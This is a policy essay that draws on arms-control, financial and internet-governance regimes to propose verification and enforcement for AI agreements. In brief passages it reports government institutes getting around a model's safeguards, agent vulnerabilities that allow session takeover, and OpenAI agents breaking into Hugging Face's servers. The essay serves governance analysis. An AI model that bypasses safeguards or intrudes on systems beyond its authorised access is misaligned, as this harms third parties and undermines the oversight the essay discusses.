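No state has a veto in the OPCW, so its members can punish a powerful country's ally. In April 2020 the organisation's investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. That July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose any others, and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the member states voted 87 to 15 to suspend its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office. Abdulghany stresses in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria remained a member and was still bound by all its obligations.

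The penalty came four years after the attacks and probably did little to Bashar al-Assad's government beyond embarrassing it. Rebels overthrew that government in December 2024. Its successor admitted inspectors, opened its records and amended the declaration, and in July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, though 19 of the 26 open questions about its weapons remained. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every step first, but members relaxed that condition in November 2025 so that the Council could take account of progress. This was a reasonable way to treat a cooperating government, but it also means that members can renegotiate the conditions for lifting a sanction.

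Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old weapons programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

An AI body that decided by majority vote could make a finding against the United States or China, which the Security Council cannot do. In a similar case, Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 because it did not win enough votes. But losing a vote will not deter a government that expects a decisive advantage from AI, and the United States and China may refuse to join a body that could impose a harsher penalty.

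### Managed access and the American exceptions

Companies could accept chemical inspections partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets unrelated to weapons. During a challenge inspection, the accused state may use managed access, which lets it cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to whether a banned chemical is present. It may also let inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random instead of opening them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in other ways.

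These measures, such as switching off computers and covering equipment, suit chemical inspections because a swab can find traces of nerve agent even when every computer in the room is off. In a data centre, most of the evidence is in the computers, so an AI agreement that copied the chemical rules unchanged would let a developer switch off the machines that inspectors need to examine. The alternative is the shared test machine that Baker and colleagues propose, but it needs far more preparation than covering equipment.

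The 1998 U.S. law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility if the inspection may threaten national security interests. Article IX of the Convention contains no such exception and obliges every member to permit a challenge inspection, so a refusal would be legal under U.S. law but would breach the Convention. Managed access is already meant to protect a country's most secret sites from rivals during inspections, which weakens the case for the exception. Any other member could also pass the same exception.

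Company owners have protections too. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, and if the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. In that case, an American judge, as well as the OPCW, must find the accuser's evidence good enough. Once the owner consents or a judge issues a warrant, deliberately obstructing the inspectors is illegal. Other provisions of the U.S. Code prohibit sending samples abroad for analysis and, unless the Convention requires otherwise, bar inspectors from examining a company's financial, pricing, personnel and research data.

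That last list would severely weaken an AI inspection, which would depend heavily on research records and interviews with staff. The rule on who may accompany inspectors is less obvious but worth copying. An FBI agent accompanies them, but officials from the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, so a company can admit inspectors without inviting an unrelated prosecution. AI developers would probably resist inspectors less if they had the same assurance about, say, copyright or tax.

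### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

Worries about commercial secrets did more damage to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, than to the later Chemical Weapons Convention. The biological treaty's ban is just as complete, but it has no inspectors, only a support unit of a few staff in Geneva. Members promised in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories, but many don't send them. A state that suspects a breach can call for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. In 2022 Russia complained about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

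The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it by building a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, and by early 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. The draft would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, and members could have requested investigations of suspicious sites or outbreaks. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said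 no further changes could rescue it. Because the negotiations worked by consensus, they collapsed.

The American delegation argued that the protocol would put confidential business information and biodefence work at risk while doing little to catch cheats. Drug companies also worried about confidentiality. A production strain, or the method for growing it, can take years of research to develop, and a visitor might learn enough to copy it from one sample or one look at the equipment. Companies also feared false accusations, because the fermenters that make vaccines can also make anthrax.

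Supporters replied that the chemical industry already operated under managed access, and that the draft left the visited state largely in control of what visitors saw. The supporters had the better case on secrets, but the Americans had the better case on detection, because a weapons maker can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample and destroy it within hours. Biology has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors look for. Leaving the visited state largely in control made the visits safe for companies but less useful for catching cheats.

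Talks resumed in a limited form in 2022, when members created a working group on strengthening the Convention, with verification on its agenda. In December 2024 the group fell just short of consensus on creating two modest bodies, one to review new science and one to promote cooperation. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. As of 2026, the Convention still has no inspectorate. The working group is supposed to finish before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

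Inspecting frontier AI developers could expose trade secrets, as inspecting biology facilities can, because an algorithm, like a production strain, is small, valuable and easy to steal. But quantities are still easier to verify in AI, because frontier training needs thousands of chips, while a small sample of a pathogen can be grown into a large stock. Negotiators could therefore begin by counting chips, and leave access to training methods until companies and inspectors have tried out ways of protecting them. Beginning with the methods would raise the same objections the United States made in 2001, when it rejected a draft verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

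### A monitoring network for a treaty that is not in force

Outsiders can check much of a country's compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty without entering the country, because a nuclear explosion sends signals across borders. The treaty provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world, and about 300 are ready. Some stations record shaking in the ground, some detect sound waves in the oceans or the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The data go to a centre in Vienna, which shares them with the states that have signed.

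The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The first, in 2006, was small, and the network was far from complete, but more than 20 seismic stations detected it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon consistent with the test.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring stations operate anyway because the signatories set up a preparatory commission in 1996 and have paid for it ever since.

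The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force. A member could then request an inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and inspectors would arrive within six days to look for aftershocks and traces of gas before they faded. At least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to vote in favour, so 22 members that wanted to avoid a quarrel could block an inspection by abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote against it.

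In February 2026, an American official accused China of a secret, very small nuclear test in 2020, which China denied. The monitoring network's data could not settle the question because such a small explosion is hard to tell from other events, and nobody had the power to order inspectors to the site.

AI training sends out no comparable signal. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing, so monitoring without consent could do little more than count data centres.

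An AI agreement should borrow the test ban treaty's preparatory commission, so that signatories could start collecting declarations and testing equipment before every legislature had ratified. It should not copy the test ban's list of 44 states that must all ratify before the treaty takes force. Requiring ratification by only the United States and China would still let either government keep the treaty out of force, but that is probably unavoidable, since neither would want to be bound without the other.

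### Two rivals inspecting each other

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It created no agency. Each side used its own military and civilian staff to inspect the other, and the two sides dealt with disputes in a joint commission.

Under New START, every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. The United States and Russia exchanged full lists twice a year and sent each other more than 25,000 notifications when weapons moved or changed status. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads, which were under covers that hid their design. If one missile in ten had secretly carried extra warheads, inspectors would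 have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles in ten checks. The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the limits, but it stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own in response. Satellites could still count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile, and American officials reported that they could no longer determine whether Russia was under the warhead limit. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor.

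New START's verification methods are encouraging for AI. Chips already have serial numbers, so the United States and China could exchange lists and check samples of them without waiting for a world agency or facing a veto. But New START's inspections depended on the broader relationship between the two countries. Russia ended them over the war in Ukraine, which had nothing to do with missile counts, and a crisis over Taiwan could end inspections under an AI agreement. Data exchanged before then would keep some value, but less than under New START, because a list of AI chips would be badly out of date within a year, while a list of missiles stays roughly accurate for several.

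American and Russian inspectors visited military bases, whereas an AI agreement with China would have to open private American data centres to Chinese officials. A 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles set a small precedent for inspecting private sites. Soviet inspectors lived for years beside a private company's rocket motor plant in Utah and checked what left its gates, while Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk. A handful of factories make the most advanced AI chips, so monitors at their gates could count the chips without relying on data centre operators' records. But the most important of those factories are in Taiwan, and a deal between Washington and Beijing would not by itself open them.

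## Memoranda of understanding and other non-binding agreements between governments

A treaty allowed American and Russian inspectors to count each other's missiles, but the United States and China have no such treaty on AI. Their September 2026 agreement to hold talks and warn each other of AI incidents appears to create no legal duty. Governments use non-binding texts for serious matters, from tracing insider trading to limiting Iran's nuclear programme. Some of these texts have changed behaviour considerably, usually because something outside the text, such as a domestic law or banks' caution, gave them practical force.

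### How lawyers tell a memorandum from a treaty

Whether a text is a treaty depends on what the governments intended. Because intent is hard to observe, lawyers look first at the wording. The British Foreign Office tells its officials to use different vocabulary in treaties and non-binding texts.

| Purpose | Usual wording in a treaty | Usual wording in a memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| To state what a government will do | "shall" | "will" |
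| To name the governments | "parties" | "participants" |
| To record consent | "agree", "undertake" | "decide", "intend" |
| To start the arrangement | "enters into force" | "comes into effect" |

Careful drafters also add a sentence denying any legal obligation, which is the clearest available evidence that a text is non-binding. Registration is weaker evidence of whether a text is binding. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. But one government can register a text that the other considers non-binding, or forget to register a real treaty.

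The leading case is *Qatar v. Bahrain*, in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, ruled in July 1994. The two countries disputed some islands and their sea boundary, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. At a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, the three countries' foreign ministers signed the minutes of a meeting. The minutes said that the Saudi king would keep mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could take the dispute to the court. Qatar did so that July. Bahrain objected that the minutes merely recorded a discussion. Its foreign minister added that he had never meant to commit his country, and that under its constitution he could not have done so by signature alone.

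The court held that the minutes listed commitments the ministers had accepted, and so created rights and duties in international law. It did not examine what the Bahraini minister had privately intended, because he had signed a text recording such commitments. Bahrain also objected that Qatar had waited six months to register the minutes, but the court held that an agreement is no less binding if a party registers it late or never. In 2017 the court found that a 2009 "Memorandum of Understanding" between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty, partly because it had a clause on entry into force.

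A government can therefore bind itself by accident if its ministers sign a list of specific promises without a disclaimer. The reverse mistake, in which the public takes a signing ceremony for a legal commitment, is probably more common. The choice between a treaty and a memorandum also affects legislatures. A British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but it doesn't have to do this for a memorandum. American law did not require the executive to report the more important non-binding instruments to Congress until 2023.

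### Securities regulators who check each other's powers first

The most useful model for AI may be a memorandum that few people outside finance have heard of. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of the world's stock market regulators, adopted it in 2002 to solve a simple problem. A fraudster in one country can trade through a broker in another, and the first country's regulator cannot order the foreign broker to hand over its records. IOSCO's memorandum expressly creates no legally binding obligations. It works in five steps:

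1. A regulator that wants to sign answers a questionnaire on how its domestic law lets it obtain each type of record, and attaches the statutes.
2. Officials from other regulators check the answers against the statutes. A committee of senior regulators then decides whether to admit the applicant.
3. If the law falls short, the regulator cannot sign. It can go on a separate list of members that have committed themselves to seeking the missing powers.
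4. A signatory that is investigating a case sends another signatory a written request, with the facts, the purpose and the records it wants.
5. The second regulator uses its own legal powers to get the records from the broker or bank, and passes them on.

The required records must be enough to reconstruct a trade, including the price, the time, the money that moved through bank and brokerage accounts, and the person who ultimately owned the account. A regulator may refuse a request on listed grounds, such as a conflict with its domestic law or with an essential national interest, but not merely because the conduct would be legal in its own country.

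About 130 regulators have signed the multilateral memorandum of understanding of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Signatories sent 56 requests for assistance under it in 2003, 526 in 2006 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s. IOSCO publishes the names of members that have not signed, and since 2013 it has limited their role in running the organisation. Signatories that stop cooperating risk suspension, but any of them can leave on 30 days' notice.

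Under the memorandum, the power to compel disclosure comes from each country's statutes, and the entry check confirms that this power exists before anyone relies on it. IOSCO does not inspect or fine anyone. In arms control, by contrast, a state usually joins first and may pass the necessary laws years later or never, as has happened with 62 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The memorandum has been weaker where a government objects to disclosure itself. China's securities regulator signed it in 2007, but for years American inspectors could not properly examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, because Beijing cited secrecy and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress passed a law to ban those companies' shares from American trading after three years without inspections. The two sides signed a short protocol in August 2022, American inspectors spent about nine weeks in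 Hong Kong, and that December the American audit regulator reported complete access for the first time. China granted this access under the threat of losing a market, after the memorandum had failed to secure it. This is also one of the few recent cases in which China let American officials go through records it considered sensitive.

AI institutes would fail IOSCO's entry test today. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models that companies choose to give them. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model or its test records, so a promise to share such evidence would cover only what companies had volunteered. The European Union could pass at least part of the test because it has legal power to evaluate models. An AI version of the memorandum could begin by asking each applicant to cite the statute that lets it obtain a developer's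 training records, safety test results and access to the model itself. Few could cite one now, but IOSCO listed members without the required powers separately, which put pressure on legislatures to amend their laws.

### Lists that move money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its 40 recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

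The FATF and its regional partner bodies check compliance with the FATF's recommendations through mutual evaluations. A team of officials from other countries studies a country's laws, then visits for about two weeks to interview regulators, prosecutors and bankers. The team grades the laws against each recommendation, and separately grades how well the system works in practice on eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict launderers. Members debate the grades at a plenary meeting before the FATF publishes the report. A country can therefore have every required law and still get poor grades. Scorecards for AI companies' published policies rarely allow for such a result.

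In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, several results could put a country under special review, including the lowest grade on six or more of the eleven outcomes. The country then usually had a year to improve. If it made too little progress, the FATF put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an action plan and deadlines. The "black list" is for the worst cases, and for years it has included Iran and North Korea. The FATF asks governments to make their banks take extra care with clients from a blacklisted country, and in serious cases to limit business with it.

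Grey-listing carries no prescribed penalty, but it seems to cost a country a lot of money. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The loss of income would be smaller than the loss of inflows. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP and portfolio investment by 2.9%.

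The size of the effect is uncertain because the FATF does not list countries at random. A country with weak courts and unstable banks is more likely to be listed and also more likely to lose investors for other reasons. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose control variables, but this can only adjust for measured differences. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records of international bank payments and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. The two results are not directly comparable, but both suggest that banks react to the list.

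Governments also react to being put on the grey list. Pakistan was on it from June 2018 to October 2022 and worked through 34 action items to get off. During that time it rewrote its financial crime laws and jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism. Laws that governments pass under this pressure may also do harm. Charities in several countries have complained that officials used the new rules to harass them.

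In the inequality for deterrence, *pS* > *G*, the evaluations supply *p* and the banks supply *S*. This works because of two conditions, and AI meets neither very well. First, thousands of banks already have to assess the risk of foreign clients, so a list gives them an immediate reason to act. The nearest equivalents in AI are the firms that sell advanced chips and cloud computing, and perhaps insurers and large customers. Listing would hurt a developer if those firms had to apply extra checks before supplying it. Second, the countries that suffer most from listing depend on foreign capital. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest grade for its handling of company ownership, but it was not listed. It would be hard to scare investors away from the country with the largest capital market, which is also home to the leading AI developers. A list would therefore put more pressure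 on a smaller country hosting a badly run data centre than on the United States or China.

### The Iran deal, a promise with inspectors

In July 2015 Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran would limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. In November the State Department told Congress that the plan was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. The text describes Iran's steps as voluntary measures.

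The inspection arrangements were nevertheless more intrusive than those of nearly any treaty. Iran agreed to apply the IAEA's Additional Protocol and to give inspectors continuous access to its enrichment plant at Natanz. The Agency would monitor the production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years and track uranium from the mines for 25. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, it and the Agency had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the eight participants had seven days to decide, by five votes if it could not reach consensus, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China had three votes between them, so they could not block a visit that the other five wanted.

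The Agency's special inspections have no such deadline. Inspectors therefore had a faster route under a voluntary text than under a binding one, probably because Iran was getting something valuable in return. An AI agreement could copy the timetable almost unchanged, but 24 days might be too long, since a cluster of 20,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks at the speeds assumed earlier.

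Iran kept to the main limits. It removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, and stayed under a cap of 300 kg of low-enriched material while the Agency reported on it every quarter. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore its sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the caps for about another year, began exceeding them in July 2019, and was enriching uranium to 60% by April 2021.

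Iran had no court that could enforce the 2015 nuclear deal, so it sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty. In October 2018 the court ordered some provisional relief for humanitarian goods, and the United States then announced that it was ending that treaty too.

Making the Iran nuclear deal a treaty would have slowed the American exit and made it more damaging diplomatically, but probably would not have prevented it. Forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in March 2015 that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen", and the next president did withdraw. But President Obama could not have won the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty, since 58 senators voted that September to move towards rejecting the deal. Treaties also proved easy to leave. The United States left the Intermediate-Range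 Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, each after six months' notice.

The imbalance of penalties seems the more important weakness. Iran faced the return of sanctions if it cheated, while the United States faced little more than complaints from its allies if it left, so *S* was very small on its side of the inequality. Leaving did deprive the United States of one tool, the "snapback" rule for restoring UN sanctions. When it tried to use the rule in August 2020, 13 of the other 14 members of the Security Council held that a country outside the deal could not do so. Britain, France and Germany had stayed in, and their use of the rule brought the sanctions back in September 2025. The rule had force because it was in a Security Council resolution, which, unlike the deal itself, binds states.

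By then the inspectors had lost much of their access, and war had broken out during Iran's dispute with the Agency over its safeguards. A deal between the United States and China would need to give each side something it would lose by leaving. That could be access to the other's chip supplies or data centre records, if the agreement released it in stages rather than all at the start.

### Testing agreements with AI developers

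On 1 April 2024 Britain and the United States signed a memorandum that linked their AI institutes. The institutes would develop tests together, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, and explore staff exchanges. Neither side promised to test any particular model, and neither could require the other to share results.

The memorandum was still useful. In November 2024 the institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. The British team found that it could routinely get around the model's built-in safeguards. A similar report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December. Institutes that share methods can also notice what one of them has missed, which matters because a clean test result is weak evidence of safety.

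The tests depended on separate agreements with the companies. In August 2024 the American institute announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, and let it work with the companies on research. The institute published only a summary, so outsiders could not see how many days of access it would get or whether it could publish a critical finding without the company's approval. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and shifted its mission towards standards, national security and American competitiveness, but the testing relationships continued.

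Later that year OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product that together could let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A company has good reason to invite this sort of testing, which finds bugs free of charge and leaves the company to decide about release. It has much less reason to invite testing that might delay a product, which is the testing a regulator would most want to take part in.

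Either side can end such an arrangement, or the company can decline to send a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Governments can also withdraw for reasons unrelated to AI. In December 2025, during a trade dispute, the United States suspended a wider technology memorandum with Britain that covered the partnership between the two institutes.

Some of this would be easy to fix without a new law. An institute could publish its memoranda, including the length and type of access (for example, to a version of the model without its safeguards) and its right to publish a summary. It could also publish a list of major releases that it did not get to test. This would be a modest version of IOSCO's list, and journalists and customers would probably use it. A government that buys AI services could go further and put the same terms in its purchasing contracts, which a court can enforce.

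### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The last official American and Chinese talks on AI before this year took place in May 2024, under President Biden. Two years later, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Trump and President Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). At trade talks in New York on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry says the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the same round of talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

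On 26 September, the week Xi was in Washington, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Super intelligence", a term that both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
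| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

Two separate press statements are poor evidence of a treaty. Under the reasoning in *Qatar v. Bahrain*, a jointly signed list of commitments could bind both countries, but neither statement mentions one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments did agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

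It is unclear whether the November round took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent's main AI news afterwards was that both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate round of talks. The officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the summit as the November round.

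The military promise is extremely hard to verify. Bessent's version covers "major" operations, a term he did not define, and an outsider who watches a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it. Still, the promise is easy to make, and each side could cite it if the other announced an autonomous command system.

Neither government has published what triggers an alert. Washington's original proposal concerned incidents that could affect national security, and in November Bessent spoke of "serious incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that public statements also did not specify who would staff the channel or what the side receiving an alert should do. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could misread a technical event in the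 other as an attack.

Suppose the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company's servers instead. Washington would have had to decide, perhaps within hours, whether a company's test gone wrong was serious enough to report to Beijing. A warning might have kept Beijing from treating the intrusion as an American cyberattack, but it would also have revealed a weakness at a leading American lab. Officials could have used that as a reason to wait unless the two governments had already agreed on which incidents to report.

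Cold War agreements were much more exact. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. From 1988 each gave at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A 1963 "Memorandum of Understanding" set up their hotline, and its annex specified the cables and teleprinters. Operators tested the line around the clock. American officials have had less success with China, whose defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

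The choice of officials may also cause problems. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both countries the people who know how to test frontier models often lack authority, while those with authority lack the expertise. The Treasury has so far led for the United States as part of trade talks, so a tariff dispute could interrupt the safety talks. Politics also limits what the two governments can agree to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

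The channel could still become partly verifiable without inspectors or a treaty. The two governments could start with one narrow kind of incident, such as an AI system from one country entering computers in the other without permission, and agree to send a warning within 24 hours of the developer or its government finding out. The country whose computers were entered will detect some of these intrusions itself and can then check whether a warning arrived. Neither side could make this check for an accident inside the other's laboratories, or for a stolen model that nobody has used yet. After a year or two, each government would have some evidence of whether to trust the other's reports on these less visible incidents.

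## Multistakeholder bodies in internet governance

Only governments take part in the US-China dialogue, although private companies build the models it concerns. Internet governance has a longer tradition of multistakeholder bodies, which include companies and civil society as well as governments. Two of the best known are the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). The IGF can only host discussions, while ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names and can stop a company from selling them.

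Governments created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) at a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, after failing to agree on whether the United States should keep its special authority over ICANN. The UN General Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025. Its mandate gives it no oversight function and makes its work non-binding. It cannot inspect a company, demand a document or punish anyone. Anyone can attend its yearly meetings. Supporters value it because activists and officials from small countries can question large companies there in public, though the companies do not have to answer or even attend.

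### Where ICANN's power comes from

A device that opens a website normally looks up the site's address in the domain name system. The root zone, at the top of that system, is a short file that lists every ending, such as .com or .org, and the servers responsible for it. ICANN, a California nonprofit formed in 1998 according to its own legal filing (ICANN, 2023), manages the file's contents.

ICANN signs contracts with registries, the companies that run generic domain endings such as .com, and with registrars, which sell names under those endings to the public. It has ordinarily required registries to deal only with registrars it has accredited, so a registrar that loses its contract can no longer sell the names. Companies accept ICANN's rules, although it is not a government regulator and has no police powers, because they need its contracts to run these endings or sell names under them.

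This power has limits. Country endings such as .uk and .de are mostly outside the contracts. Network operators could also switch to a different root file, since no law requires them to use ICANN's. They keep using ICANN's because an address that works for only some people is not very useful.

The *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* lets ICANN audit a registrar up to twice a year and visit its offices on ten days' notice. The registrar must hand over records on request, and a senior officer must certify each year that it complies. ICANN may bar a registrar from taking on new domain names for up to twelve months, or terminate its contract. The registrar can challenge either penalty before an arbitrator.

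The agreement also provides a way to update duties without letting a company drop them, a problem that company AI policies have not solved. Registrars must follow policies that ICANN's community adopts later, within an agreed range of topics. To amend the contract for all registrars, ICANN needs their approval, for example from registrars that together hold 90% of the names. An amendment in force since April 2024 requires registrars to act promptly against phishing (impersonating a trusted organisation to steal data), malware and similar abuse. Needing the industry's approval slows ICANN down, but no single registrar can rewrite its own obligations.

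### One complaint, from inquiry to termination

In spring 2026 ICANN took up a complaint about a domain name sold by Trustname, a small Estonian registrar. Someone was using the name to impersonate an organisation that settles domain disputes and to collect people's personal information. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026) records what followed:

1. On 21 April ICANN sent Trustname a private notice with a week to reply. A registrar normally gets up to three private inquiries, but ICANN went straight to an "escalated" notice because Trustname had already promised in February to fix the same fault.
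2. Trustname's first reply was inadequate, and its second, on 19 May, confirmed the violation.
3. On 10 June ICANN published a breach notice covering this complaint and three other cases. Trustname had 21 days to put things right.

ICANN issued three more breach notices over the summer and terminated the contract on 27 August, effective 11 September, 143 days after that first notice. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* says the median share of Trustname's domain names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August. ICANN arranged for another registrar to take over the remaining names so customers would not lose them.

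Trustname was never suspended, but ICANN suspended a Dubai registrar, Intracom, in 2022 for failing to pay its fees. ICANN's *Notice of Suspension of Registrar's Ability to Create New Registered Names* (2022) lists three inquiries in February and March, a breach notice in April, and a 90-day ban on registering new names from July. Intracom could still serve its existing customers but had to announce the ban on its website. It kept its contract that time. In a later case, ICANN extended the deadline for curing a breach five times before ending the contract, according to its *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2025).

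Few complaints get that far. The figures for 2025 come from ICANN's *2025 Registrar Complaints per Compliance Approach & Process*.

| Stage in 2025 | All complaints about registrars | Complaints about abuse | Unpaid fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 17,884 | 10,206 | 17 |
| First inquiry sent | 2,043 | 541 | 13 |
| Breach notice | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Suspension | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 8 | 0 | 6 |

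ICANN ended six contracts over 17 fee cases and none over more than 10,000 abuse complaints, though some of the terminations followed breach notices from the previous year. Unpaid fees are easy to prove. A slow response to abuse is harder to prove because ICANN has to establish what evidence the registrar had and when, and attackers increasingly build pages that load only for their victims.

ICANN's staff argue that formal breach notices are a small part of their enforcement work. Their *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) reports 3,919 enforcement actions in the 20 months to December 2025 but only 22 public breach notices, because most firms fixed the problem before ICANN issued one. The staff also say many complaints give them nothing to act on. One group sent hundreds of reports to registrars and complained to ICANN the same day, before the registrars could have investigated.

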